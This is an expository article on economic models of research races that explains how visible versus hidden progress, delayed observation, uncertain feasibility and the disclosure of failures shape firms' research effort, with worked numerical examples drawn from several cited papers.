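# Hidden and Visible Progress in Research Races: What Rivals Can See and What They Choose to Reveal

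## Research races and what competitors can see

A research race is a competition in which several parties work towards the same discovery and the first to make it gets most of the reward. In the textbook case, a patent race, the first firm to make a patentable invention gets the exclusive right to it, and a rival that finishes a month later may get nothing for years of work. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, and some now apply the same tools to the companies that build advanced AI systems.

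How much a competitor spends on research depends on how far ahead it thinks its rivals are. The earliest models left out this effect because each firm chose its research spending once, at the start, and could not adjust it as it learned more. Models from the 1980s let firms watch one another and respond, but most of them assumed that every firm knows where every other firm stands. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, calls that assumption extreme because firms often do research in secret. His model is a convenient place to start because its two versions differ only in whether progress is visible or hidden.

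### A race in two stages

Two firms compete for a prize worth *v*. The first to make two breakthroughs, one after the other, takes the whole prize, and the race ends. A single breakthrough earns nothing. At any moment, the firm with more breakthroughs is the leader and the other is the follower.

Breakthroughs arrive by chance, at a rate that each firm controls. This hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a breakthrough arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If time is measured in years, a hazard rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years. Effort represents a firm's research spending at a given moment. Kocourek measures it by the hazard rate that the spending produces, so an effort of 0.5 is a hazard rate of 0.5.

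In this model, a firm that has worked on a stage for five years without a breakthrough is no closer to one than a firm that began the stage yesterday. This is a strong simplification, since people do learn from failed attempts, but it means that a firm's position depends only on the stages it has completed.

Effort *e* costs ½α*e*² per unit of time, where α is a cost parameter, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, so a firm with anything to gain never stops work altogether. Both firms discount the future at a rate *r*, so they value a prize less the longer they have to wait for it. The parameters α, *r* and the prize *v* matter only through the combination α*r*/*v*, which Kocourek calls research difficulty. It is high when effort is expensive, the firms are impatient or the prize is small.

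To predict what the firms do, Kocourek looks for equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither firm could do better if only it changed its plan. In these equilibria, each firm's plan depends only on where the two firms stand, or where they think they stand, so firms don't make threats or punish each other for past actions.

### What a rival might observe

Seeing a rival's progress can mean seeing its spending, its intermediate breakthroughs, the technical content of those breakthroughs, or only its final victory.

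How quickly firms see each other's spending can affect whether they compete at all. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyses firms that gain experience simply by doing research, all at the same fixed intensity. It assumes that the research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue to the end. Any head start is then decisive, because the leader will reach the point where continuing is profitable before the follower does. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at once, even though it might still have won the patent by luck. In another version, firms can vary their spending, and each sees the other's only after a delay. A follower can then catch up before the leader has time to respond, which makes real competition possible. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start becomes decisive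 again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related question, how soon a firm notices that its rival has stopped spending altogether, for technologies that carry a risk of disaster.

A firm may learn of a rival's intermediate breakthrough without knowing anything about the rival's budget. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues also have a two-stage model, in which they assume that a preliminary invention becomes public knowledge as soon as it is discovered. A firm with less experience may get lucky, finish the first stage ahead of its rival and become the favourite, so a firm that is slightly behind may have reason to stay in the race.

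Progress is public when rivals see each other's intermediate breakthroughs and private when they do not. Some cases fall in between. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a version of its model in which a rival sees an AI firm's internal capabilities only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys them.

A firm can prove that it has solved a problem without revealing how. Kocourek's examples of this verifiable disclosure are a drug company publishing the results of audited trials without the details of the drug, and a phone maker releasing a video of a working prototype. A competitor that had not made the same progress could not produce such proof. If technical content does get out, rivals can use it to make their own research easier, which is called a spillover. Kocourek rules out spillovers to isolate the effect of learning that a rival has made progress.

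In these models, every firm can see when someone wins the race, so even under complete secrecy each firm knows whether the race is still going. When progress is private, a firm must also form a belief, which is the probability it assigns to something it cannot see, such as its rival having passed the first stage. This belief changes as time passes without a winner. If progress is public, the firm observes its rival's progress directly.

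A firm that has just had a breakthrough changes how hard it works, so a rival watching its budget could often infer the breakthrough. Kocourek therefore has to hide both effort and breakthroughs in the private version of his race. In the public version, each firm sees the other's completed stages but not its effort. This limits the firms little, because a firm that knows its rival's position can calculate what the rival will do.

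### Effort when progress is public

The public version is the benchmark for what follows. It goes back to two 1987 papers, one by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro and the other, *Racing with Uncertainty*, by Christopher Harris and John Vickers. Kocourek combines Grossman and Shapiro's discounting with a quadratic cost of effort, which makes the results precise enough to compute.

Every position in the race has a value to the firm that occupies it: the discounted winnings it can expect from there on, less the research costs still to come. Suppose the next breakthrough would raise that value by an amount *G*. Per unit of time, effort *e* brings in *eG* on average and costs ½α*e*². The difference is greatest where a little more effort would cost exactly what it brings, that is, where α*e* = *G*. So

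*e* = *G*/α

Effort equals the gain in value from the next breakthrough, divided by the cost parameter. The rival's position affects effort only by changing how much that breakthrough is worth.

To find the gains, one needs the values of the positions. Write *V* for the value of a firm's position, *f* for the rival's effort, and *L* for what the firm would lose if the rival made its next breakthrough. In equilibrium

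*rV* = ½α*e*² − *fL*

The left side is the return the firm needs on a position worth *V*. On the right, the first term is the firm's expected gain from its own research, minus the research costs, and the second is its expected loss from the rival's research. Each position has its own equation, and one can solve them backwards from the finish.

Kocourek proves that the system has a single solution, in which a firm still in the first stage lowers its effort when its rival passes that stage, and a firm that has already passed it raises its effort when its rival catches up. Both results hold at every level of research difficulty.

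### A worked example

This example uses a discount rate of 0.1, a prize of 1 and a cost parameter α of 1. When both firms are one step from the end, a breakthrough by either finishes the race, so a firm gains 1 − *V* if it wins and loses *V* if its rival does. Since α is 1, effort *e* equals the gain from winning, so *V* = 1 − *e*. Both firms choose the same effort, so the value equation reduces to 1.5*e*² − 0.9*e* − 0.1 = 0, which has a positive root of 0.696. The remaining positions are solved in the same way, with the leader's and follower's equations solved together and the starting position solved last.

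| Position of the firm | Value now | Value after its next breakthrough | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the start | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Follower, rival one stage ahead | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Leader, rival one stage behind | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Both firms one step from the end | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

These numbers are calculated from the model, not measured in any industry. In each row, the effort is the difference between the two values.

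The follower's row matters most for what comes later. When its rival makes the first breakthrough, the follower cuts its effort from 0.35 to 0.25, or by about 29 per cent. At the start a breakthrough would have given it a lead worth 0.53, but now it would give only a tie worth 0.30, because competing from a tie this close to the end takes a lot of effort. The value of the follower's present position has also dropped, from 0.18 to 0.05, which by itself would make a breakthrough more attractive. With the effort costs assumed here, this is outweighed by the drop in what a breakthrough would achieve. This is the competition effect, in which news of a rival's progress lowers a follower's effort because winning has become less likely. In the example the follower's chance of winning falls from one half to about 17 per cent.

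The prize is worth 1 to the leader whatever the rival does, but the value of the leader's current position falls from 0.53 to 0.30 when the rival catches up. The leader therefore gains more by winning at once, and it raises its effort from 0.47 to 0.70, an increase of 48 per cent. The firm that has just caught up raises its effort from 0.25 to 0.70, so its spending per unit of time rises almost eightfold.

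A firm with no rival would work at 0.27 in the first stage and 0.36 in the second, so rivalry raises effort in every position except the follower's. The two firms' combined pace hardly changes at the first breakthrough, rising from 0.70 to 0.72, because the new leader speeds up slightly more than the follower slows down. If the follower catches up, the combined pace nearly doubles to 1.39.

These results depend more on the shape of the cost curve than on the discount rate. Tripling the discount rate to 0.3 leaves the follower's cut at about 29 per cent, though it shrinks the leader's response to being caught from 48 to 28 per cent. Grossman and Shapiro allowed a wider class of costs. By Kocourek's account, they found that a firm one step from the end still works hardest against a level rival, and a leader still works harder than a follower, but a follower need not slow down when it falls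 behind and may even speed up. The competition effect is therefore less secure than the leader's reaction. It can also be much stronger than in the example. Where research has a fixed running cost, as in the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower that sees a rival's breakthrough may quit altogether.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired volunteers anonymously in races where both players' positions were visible. Tied players invested most on average, followed by leaders and then followers, as the theory predicts. But progress in that experiment followed from investment with no luck involved, and players could learn something from each other's work. An earlier experiment by Daniel Zizzo (2002) tested the model of *Racing with Uncertainty*, in which chance plays a part. Kassab and Xie report that leaders there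 did not invest more than followers, and that investment did not respond to the size of the gap as predicted. The predicted ranking seems to hold when progress follows predictably from investment, but has little support when progress depends partly on luck, as it does in most research.

Even in theory, the benchmark applies only if each firm learns of its rival's breakthrough as soon as it happens. The follower in the example drops to 0.25 because it knows that it is behind. Without that knowledge, it would observe no change when its rival made a breakthrough, which leaves open how hard it would work.

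## How hidden progress affects a follower's effort

A follower that learns of its rival's progress late or not at all has to act on a guess. The leader may be guessing too, because it may not notice the follower catching up. Even a short delay in learning of the leader's progress can keep a follower in the race.

### A delay in seeing the rival

Fudenberg and colleagues study such a delay in a race where progress doesn't depend on luck. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps gets the patent. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step or take two. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm without a rival would always take them one at a time. Each firm knows what its rival did in every earlier period but not what the rival is doing in the current one. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the patent goes to the one with more steps in total,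 and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. The follower can't finish with a single step, so its only real options are to quit or to take two.

| Leader's choice | If the follower quits | If the follower takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Leader 9, follower 0 | Leader 4, follower 2 |
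| Two steps | Leader 7, follower 0 | Leader 7, follower −3 |

In equilibrium, both firms choose at random. If the leader expected the follower to quit, it would take only the one cheap step, and the follower could then force a tie by taking two. If the leader expected the follower to take two steps, it would take two itself and win outright, and the follower would lose the 3 it had spent. The leader takes one step with probability 0.6, so a follower that takes two steps has an expected prize of 0.6 × 5 = 3, which equals the cost of those steps. The follower quits with probability 0.6, so the leader's expected payoff is 7 whether it takes one step or two.

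The follower thus stays in the race 40 per cent of the time and catches the leader in 24 per cent of cases. If the leader could see the follower's two steps as they began, it would match them, and the follower would quit at once. The delay in seeing them costs the leader 2 and raises the firms' combined spending from 1 to an average of 3. The follower's expected payoff is zero either way, and the patent arrives in the same period.

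The more ground a follower can gain unseen, the further behind it can be and still compete. In one period it can gain at most one step on a leader that keeps moving. A follower two steps back would still be behind when the leader found out, so it quits. Firms that are level both take two steps per period, at least when they are close enough to the finish for this to be profitable. A more valuable patent doesn't keep a follower two steps back in the race, but it leads a follower one step back to start competing further from the finish.

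Fudenberg and colleagues then halve the delay. In each shorter period, a firm can cover half a step cheaply or a full step at a higher cost, so a follower competes only if it is no more than half a step behind. As the delay approaches zero, so does the largest gap a follower will try to close. This is why a tiny head start is decisive when firms see each other's spending immediately.

The follower's payoff of exactly zero is specific to this example, as Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A follower could expect a profit if chance played a large enough role in the research and the delay were long enough. An infinite delay would bring back the earliest patent-race models, in which firms fix their spending at the start and several can make money at the same time.

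### What a firm infers from silence

In the private version of Kocourek's two-stage race, a firm cannot see its rival's progress until someone wins. Before then, its only clue to the rival's position is that the race is still going.

Let *p* be the firm's belief that its rival has passed the first stage, given that the rival has not yet won. Let *e*₀ be the rival's effort before its first breakthrough and *e*₁ its effort afterwards. Because effort equals the hazard rate, two things can happen in a short time Δ:

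- With probability (1 − *p*)*e*₀Δ, the rival makes its first breakthrough.
- With probability *pe*₁Δ, the rival makes its second breakthrough and wins.

If the race is still going after this time, the second event did not happen, and the firm has to leave it out of account. By Bayes' rule, its new belief is the probability that the rival is now between the two breakthroughs, divided by the probability that it has not won:

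new *p* = [*p*(1 − *e*₁Δ) + (1 − *p*)*e*₀Δ] / (1 − *pe*₁Δ)

Subtracting the old *p*, dividing by Δ and letting Δ shrink to zero gives the rate at which the belief changes:

d*p*/d*t* = (1 − *p*)(*e*₀ − *pe*₁)

The term *e*₀ raises the belief, because the rival has had more time to make its first breakthrough. The term *pe*₁ lowers it, because a rival past the first stage would have had more time to win, yet the rival has not won.

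An example with fixed hazard rates shows how the two forces combine. Suppose a rival makes its first breakthrough at a rate of 0.5 a year and then its second, which wins the race, at a rate of 1 a year. Out of 1,000 such rivals, after one year about 607 have made no breakthrough, 239 have made only the first and 154 have won. A firm in a race that is still going knows that its rival is not among the 154, so it puts the probability that the rival has made the first breakthrough at 239 out of 846, or about 28 per cent. After two years the figures are 368, 233 and 399, and the probability rises to about 39 per cent.

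However long the race lasts, the belief never goes above 50 per cent. Among rivals still racing, the group in the first stage shrinks at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the whole group shrinks at a rate of *p* × 1, where *p* is the share past the first stage, because only those rivals can win. When *p* is 0.5, the two rates are equal and the proportions stop changing. A rival that passed the first stage long ago would probably have won already, so a long silence suggests that it either is still in that stage or passed it recently.

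*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that can keep a first success secret. These firms also infer that a rival that has not finished the second stage is less likely to have finished the first.

In general the belief settles at *e*₀/*e*₁ if *e*₁ is larger. If the second stage were slower, the belief would climb towards 1, because even a rival that was well ahead would need a long time to win. A follower could then take little reassurance from a rival's silence. Kocourek proves that this case cannot arise in his race, because a firm always works harder after its first breakthrough than before. But his two stages are equally difficult, and a real project may well have a slow last stage.

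To make this inference, the firm must also know how hard its rival works in each stage. In equilibrium it can calculate this, because both firms have the same costs and each correctly anticipates the other's plan. A firm that misjudged its rival's budget would draw the wrong conclusion from the same lack of news.

### How effort changes while nothing happens

As in the public race, a firm's effort is proportional to the value that its next breakthrough would add, but the values move differently. In the public race a firm's value jumps when the rival makes a breakthrough and is constant in between. In the private race it drifts as the firm's belief changes, and it drops suddenly only if the rival wins. Since the rival wins at a rate of *pe*₁, as far as the firm can tell, the value *V* of its position satisfies

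*rV* = ½α*e*² − *pe*₁*V* + d*V*/d*t*

The second term is the expected loss from the rival winning, which would reduce the firm's value to zero. The last term is the drift.

Kocourek proves that this race has a single symmetric equilibrium, one in which both firms follow the same plan. He also proves that a firm's effort falls gradually during the first stage, jumps when the firm makes its first breakthrough, and then keeps rising until someone wins.

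After its breakthrough, the firm gradually works harder as it comes to think that its rival is probably just as close to the end. In the public race, the leader also works harder when its rival catches up, but all at once.

A firm still in the first stage reduces its effort over time because the gain from passing that stage shrinks. Its position is uncertain both before and after it passes, and both positions lose value over time. The later position is better but loses value faster, because a firm that has passed the first stage has more to lose from a rival close to the finish than a firm that has not.

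The path below shows how large these changes are. It comes from solving Kocourek's equations numerically for the example used in the public race, with a discount rate of 0.1.

| Time without a winner | Belief that the rival has passed the first stage | Effort of a firm in the first stage | Effort of a firm past the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| One year | 23% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
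| Three years | 41% | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Long run | 52% | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The long-run figures can be checked by hand. Once the belief has settled, *pe*₁ equals *e*₀ and the drift is zero, which leaves two equations:

½*e*₁² = (0.1 + *e*₀)(1 − *e*₁)

½*e*₀² + (0.1 + *e*₀)*e*₀ = ½*e*₁²

Their solution is *e*₀ = 0.304 and *e*₁ = 0.582, and the belief is the ratio of the two, about 0.52.

A firm that makes its first breakthrough after three years moves from the third column to the fourth, so its effort jumps from 0.31 to 0.56. If its rival makes the breakthrough instead, the firm does not react, because it cannot know this has happened. It has already been reducing its effort since the start to allow for that possibility.

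### Who works harder when progress is hidden

A follower stuck in the first stage has a long-run effort level of 0.30. If it knew it was behind, its effort would be only 0.25, so secrecy raises its effort by about a fifth. A firm that has passed the first stage has an effort level of 0.58, compared with 0.70 if it knew its rival had also passed that stage, so secrecy lowers effort in a close finish by about a sixth.

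A firm that can't tell two situations apart has to choose one effort for both. In this example, its choice is close to the average of the efforts it would make if progress were public, weighted by how likely it thinks each situation is. Followers therefore work harder than they would if progress were public, but firms that are level in the first stage work less hard, because each thinks it might be behind. A leader also works harder than it would if it knew it was ahead, at 0.58 instead of 0.47, because it thinks its rival might have caught up.

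The effect of secrecy on the pace of the whole race depends on the firms' actual positions. The table shows the two firms' combined effort, using the long-run figures for the private race.

| Actual positions | Combined effort, public progress | Combined effort, private progress |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| One firm a stage ahead | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Both past the first stage | 1.39 | 1.16 |

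Secrecy speeds up the race when one firm is ahead and slows it down when the firms are level. In this example, these effects nearly cancel out over the whole race, so the average wait until someone wins is about three years in both settings.

These comparisons are numerical, and Kocourek's proofs about effort over time do not establish them for every level of research difficulty. They also hold when the discount rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1. At the higher rate, a stuck follower works at 0.29 in the long run, compared with 0.23 if it knew it was behind. A firm past the first stage works at 0.64, compared with 0.74 in a known tie.

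A more demanding assumption is that firms can adjust their spending by small amounts. Kocourek contrasts his model with an earlier one by Sidartha Gordon (2011), in which effort is either low or high. In Gordon's model, a firm responds to information about its rival only if it was already close to switching levels. A follower already at the low level might do the same whether or not it knew it was behind. Secrecy would make more difference to a research group choosing how many people to assign to a project than to one choosing only whether to continue it.

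The steady decline in a stuck firm's effort while nobody wins also depends on both firms starting from the same point. Kocourek considers a race in which one firm, the favourite, may have passed the first stage before the race begins. Its rival is worried at first, but as time passes without a win, the rival's belief that the favourite is ahead eventually falls towards its resting level. If the rival is still in the first stage, it then becomes more optimistic and works harder again.

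### When only the follower's progress is hidden

In Kocourek's private race, each firm knows equally little about the other's progress. In other races, everyone knows which firm started ahead, but it may be unclear whether the other has caught up. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) analyses a contest of this kind, in which the leader starts with one of the two breakthroughs it needs and the follower starts with none. The organiser can announce the follower's first breakthrough as soon as it happens or say nothing until the contest ends.

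Unlike the patent race, this contest has a deadline, after which nobody gets the prize, and a leader that tends to procrastinate. The leader is present-biased, meaning that it gives today's costs too much weight compared with later rewards, so it starts work only when the deadline is close enough. The follower works from the beginning but gives up if its first breakthrough has not come by a certain time, because too little time is left to make two.

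Chen and Liu prove that the follower keeps trying at least as long when its progress is hidden as when it is public. In the public contest, the leader starts work sooner when it learns of the follower's first breakthrough. The follower can foresee this, so it expects to gain less from a breakthrough and has less reason to keep trying for one. If the breakthrough is hidden, the follower can work on the second stage while the leader is still idle.

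The follower in this contest knows exactly where it stands, and it persists because the leader may not notice that it has caught up. A stuck firm in Kocourek's race, by contrast, persists out of ignorance. This contest is closer to the delay model of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a follower stays in the race because it can catch up before the leader responds. A follower can thus benefit from secrecy in two ways, by not knowing how far ahead its rival is and by not being seen to catch up.

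The effect of hidden progress on the leader's effort is less clear. If progress is public, the leader starts early if the follower has made its breakthrough and late if it has not. If progress is hidden, the leader starts at a time between these two. This can raise or lower the leader's total work, depending on the details, and Chen and Liu could compare the two cases only with numerical examples. In these, the leader starts earlier when progress is public, unless the deadline is very short. An organiser that hides the follower's progress may therefore keep the follower in the contest longer but let the leader start later.

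### Whether firms gain from secrecy

Secrecy has two opposing effects on the firms' own payoffs. Firms that know less about each other choose their efforts less well, sometimes working hard when they are safely ahead and sometimes easing off when they are tied. But firms that are unsure whether they are tied also compete less fiercely near the finish, which saves both firms money.

Kocourek compares what a firm can expect at the start of the race when progress is private and when it is public. Private progress is better for the firms when research difficulty, α*r*/*v*, is below about 0.1456, and public progress is better above that level. Kocourek found this threshold numerically and did not prove it.

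One can't measure research difficulty directly, but it determines how much a firm without a rival would expect to earn. At the threshold, such a firm would expect to keep about 29 per cent of the patent's value after accounting for its costs and the wait. Secrecy suits the firms when research is easier and more profitable than that. In easy research, a firm that has fallen behind is likely to catch up soon, so much of the race takes place between firms close to the finish, where secrecy saves the most. In difficult research, a follower may stay behind for a long time. If it knows it is behind, it can limit its losses, and the leader can work more slowly.

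Across the range that Kocourek examines, a firm's expected payoff in the private race is within roughly half a per cent of its payoff in the public one. In the running example, with a difficulty of 0.1, a firm at the start can expect about 0.18 in both. The difference is surprisingly small, given that secrecy changes a follower's effort by a fifth. This suggests that a firm choosing between the two settings in advance would care much less about the difference than a firm already in the race, for which a rival's decision to speed up or slow down can matter a great deal.

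The comparison also leaves out everyone except the two firms. Their payoffs count the prize and the research costs, so a change that makes both firms work less can be good for them even if it delays the discovery. Users of a new drug, however, care how soon it arrives and gain nothing from lower research costs. But in the race studied by Fudenberg and colleagues, a larger prize makes firms that are level duplicate each other's work at high cost, and society benefits only if the earlier discovery is worth the extra expense. If a technology becomes more dangerous when firms hurry, even an earlier discovery could count as a loss.

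## Learning from rivals when the goal may be impossible

In the races described so far, both firms know that they will reach the goal if they work long enough. In many research projects, firms can't be sure of this. A drug company trying a new way to treat a disease doesn't know whether the treatment will work in people, and several years without a result could be due to bad luck or a mistaken idea. What a firm sees of its rivals then affects whether it thinks the project can succeed, as well as how it judges its own chances in the race.

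### How silence lowers confidence

Suppose a firm thinks a project has a 50 per cent chance of being feasible. Any firm working on a feasible project makes a breakthrough at a rate of 0.5 a year. Out of 1,000 such projects, 500 would be feasible, and a firm working alone would make a breakthrough on about 197 of them within a year. That leaves 303 feasible projects and 500 impossible ones, which the firm cannot tell apart. After a year without a breakthrough of its own, the firm should put the chance that its project is feasible at 303 out of 803, or about 38 per cent.

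Now suppose two firms work on each project and each would see the other's breakthrough. After a year, only 184 of the feasible projects are still without a breakthrough, so a firm that has seen none lowers its belief that its project is feasible to 184 out of 684, or about 27 per cent. A firm working alone would take two years without a breakthrough to become that pessimistic. If neither firm has made a breakthrough after two years, the belief falls to about 12 per cent.

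If *p* is the belief that the project is feasible and *h* is the firms' combined hazard rate on a feasible project, then during a silence

d*p*/d*t* = −*p*(1 − *p*)*h*

A second firm working equally hard doubles *h*, so confidence that the goal is possible falls twice as fast. A rival's silence may reassure a firm that it has not fallen behind, but it also makes the goal seem less achievable.

This calculation assumes that the rival is still trying. If the rival gave up six months ago without telling anyone, its silence since then is no evidence about the project. Its reason for quitting might be evidence, so much of the research on these races studies what firms can learn from a rival's exit.

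### When a rival makes a breakthrough

When a firm learns of a rival's breakthrough, it no longer doubts that the goal can be reached. This raises its effort, which is called the encouragement effect. The competition effect still lowers its effort, because the firm is now behind.

The two-stage race from the earlier worked example shows how the balance depends on what the firms believed beforehand. Suppose progress is public, the firms can see each other's effort, and the first breakthrough by either firm proves that the whole project is feasible. The effort levels below come from solving this version numerically.

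| Belief that the project is feasible | Effort before the rival's breakthrough | Effort afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.25 | −29% |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.25 | About zero |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.25 | +35% |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.25 | About +155% |

After a rival's breakthrough, a follower's effort always ends up at 0.25, because it now knows both that the project is feasible and that it is behind. A follower that was already confident slows down, while one that had serious doubts was barely working before and now works harder. In this example the two effects cancel out if the follower initially put the chance that the project was feasible at about 70 per cent. If the first breakthrough left the last stage in doubt, the news would be less encouraging, and the balance would shift towards the competition effect.

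Jay Pil Choi (1991) modelled a race in which firms don't know how quickly their research is likely to succeed. When a rival achieves an intermediate success, a follower learns that it has lost ground but also that the technology is more promising than it thought, so it may do more research. In a model by David Malueg and Shunichi Tsutsui (1997), as time passes without a success, firms become more pessimistic about how easy the innovation is, cut their spending and may eventually leave the race.

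Economists also use "encouragement effect" in an older sense, for situations where people share the results of their experiments. Dong (2016) explains in *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* that, in this sense, people experiment more because they expect others to experiment more in future. In Dong's model, one of two players has better private information, and the other infers from its sustained effort that the project is promising. Neither player loses anything when the other succeeds, so no competition effect offsets this good news.

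### When results arrive late

Firms often know that a rival has begun an experiment long before anyone knows its result. In *Racing with a rearview mirror*, Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) model investors who arrive one after another, each with a single chance to invest in a technology that may not work. Everyone sees each investment immediately but learns its result only after a fixed lag. The first investor to succeed takes the whole prize. Each investor therefore has to worry that the technology may not work and that an earlier investment whose result is still pending may win the prize.

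In one numerical example, investors begin with 40 per cent confidence in the technology, and an investor with no competition would need about 29 per cent to go ahead. If results were immediate, everyone would invest fully until confidence fell to 29 per cent and then stop permanently. If results take a year to arrive, investors invest fully for about half a year and then stop, because too many earlier attempts could still succeed. When the first results come in as failures, investment resumes at 40 per cent of the full amount and then declines.

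The investors in this second burst are more pessimistic than those who stayed out during the break. They invest anyway because each failure that comes to light, though it lowers everyone's confidence, also removes a competitor who might have got there first.

Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the search for planets around other stars. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, astronomers had searched for a decade and found nothing. This made success seem less likely, but it had also driven away many competitors. He and his supervisor, Michel Mayor, announced a discovery in 1995 and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

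The breaks disappear if the lag is short enough. Whatever the lag, total investment over time is the same as it would be if a single funding agency coordinated all the investors. But because each investor has only one chance, too many invest early and duplicate one another's attempts. An agency could hold some money back until it saw the first results.

### What a firm learns when a rival quits

In the models so far, the firms have had the same evidence about the project. In practice, each firm has its own laboratory results, and its rivals may see only whether it is still in the race. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, study two such firms, each with private information about how quickly the invention is likely to come.

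While a rival stays in the race, a firm has some reason to think that the rival's private evidence is good, but it loses that reason when the rival quits. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and each firm runs a private test that comes out positive for 75 per cent of feasible projects and 25 per cent of impossible ones. A firm with a positive test is 75 per cent confident that the project is feasible. If it knew that its rival also had a positive test, it would be 90 per cent confident. If the rival quits, revealing a negative test, the firm's confidence falls to 50 per cent. A firm that needs to be 60 per cent confident to justify its costs would then quit too, and would regret the money it had already spent.

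Moscarini and Squintani call this regret the survivor's curse. It can lead two firms to quit at almost the same time even when their costs and potential rewards differ greatly. With shared information, the firm with lower costs or more to gain would normally continue longer. An outsider might think that both firms had independently found the project hopeless, when the second had mostly reacted to the first one's exit.

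The 2007 draft of *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* finds that pessimistic firms leave too soon. If society values early discovery highly enough, the firms together do too little research. Standard patent-race models, by contrast, usually predict too much research, because each firm ignores the losses that its success would impose on the others.

Better private information can even put a firm at a disadvantage. In *Startups and Upstarts*, Awaya and Krishna (2021) analyse a race between an established firm and a startup that are identical except that the established firm knows more about whether the innovation is feasible. They find an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and expects higher profits. When the gap in information is large, this is the only equilibrium outcome.

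This is because the startup has more to learn by watching its rival. A startup with discouraging evidence of its own may still stay for a while to see whether the established firm does, because the established firm's evidence is more reliable. If the established firm keeps investing, the startup can stay in the race with more confidence. An established firm with discouraging evidence has little reason to wait to see what a less informed rival does, so it leaves early, even from some races that the startup goes on to win. The startup has this advantage only if it can see whether the established firm is still investing.

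### Dead ends that firms keep to themselves

A firm that discovers an approach can't work may want its rival to keep trying it. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms that can each choose between a risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and a safer one. An earlier version of the model, *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, shows why a firm might keep a dead end secret. After finding it, the firm can move to the safe line. If it announced the finding, its rival would move there too and compete with it, so it stays silent to keep the safe line to itself for longer.

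When a firm finds a dead end and keeps quiet, its rival may waste time and money on research the first firm already knows to be fruitless. Silence can also lead a firm to abandon the risky line of research too early. A firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still trying or has found a dead end, so it may give up even though nobody has found anything wrong with the line. Akcigit and Liu also work out a centralized arrangement that gives firms an incentive to report their actions and findings promptly.

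### Whether failures should be public

The usual argument for publishing failed research is that it would reduce this duplication and correct the distorted picture readers get when only successes appear. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) collects some of the evidence. One study it cites found that results showing no significant effect were 40 per cent less likely to be published than significant ones. Another found positive results in 94 per cent of published antidepressant trials, but in only 51 per cent when unpublished trials were included. In 2015 the World Health Organization declared that researchers have a duty to publish negative and inconclusive results.

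Bobtcheff and colleagues nevertheless argue that forcing researchers to reveal failures need not make society better off. In their model, two firms study the same project and decide when to launch it. Launching costs *I*, and only the first firm to launch a good project earns revenue, which is set at 1. Bad news comes only if the project is bad, in which case each firm receives it at some random time and quits. A firm therefore grows more confident that the project is good the longer it hears nothing.

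When firms can see each other quit, the absence of bad news is more reassuring, and both become confident sooner. When exits are hidden, a rival that hasn't launched when expected may have found a flaw and left, so being free to launch first is a bad sign. This is the winner's curse known from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Firms compensate by testing for longer.

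One of the paper's numerical examples assumes a 50 per cent chance that the project is good, a launch cost of 0.7 and a discovery rate for flaws of 0.8 a year. If exits are public, both firms try to launch after about 0.53 years. If exits are hidden, neither launches before about 1.06 years, and after that each chooses its launch date at random.

Whether or not they publish failures, the firms launch when they are exactly 70 per cent confident, the point where a launch breaks even. A firm without competition would profit from waiting for more certainty, but here a rival could launch slightly earlier and take everything. About 43 per cent of bad projects reach launch in both cases. Publishing failures makes the firms better informed at every date, but competition then makes them launch earlier, which cancels the whole benefit.

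Whether society gains then depends on costs and benefits that the firms ignore. Suppose a successful launch brings others an extra benefit *S*, and a failed one does them extra harm *F*. At the moment of launch, the expected effect on others is

0.7*S* − 0.3*F*

Public failures make this gamble happen sooner. That is good if *S* is more than about 43 per cent of *F* and bad if it is less. Sooner is probably better for a vaccine with large benefits to people who never take it. But if a drug has dangerous side effects that may be discovered only after it goes on sale, society may prefer the delay that secrecy causes.

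The argument is seriously limited as a case against publishing failures, because firms in this model learn about the project for free and pay only when they launch it. The model therefore leaves out the waste that worries Akcigit and Liu, where one firm pays to repeat another's failed research. In a field where trials are the main expense, the savings from published failures could easily outweigh the cost of earlier launches.

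Bobtcheff and colleagues find that making failures public can become desirable when competition is less intense, so that the firm that launches second still earns a large enough share. They recommend that governments deal with winner-takes-all rewards before regulating transparency. Paying researchers to publish failures doesn't solve the problem, because fear of being beaten still determines when they launch.

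The kind of news that research produces also matters. The winner's curse arises when firms hide bad news. *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021) studies researchers who may instead find good news. It shows that sharing results can lead to more experimentation and higher welfare, depending on how uncertain it is that a breakthrough is feasible.

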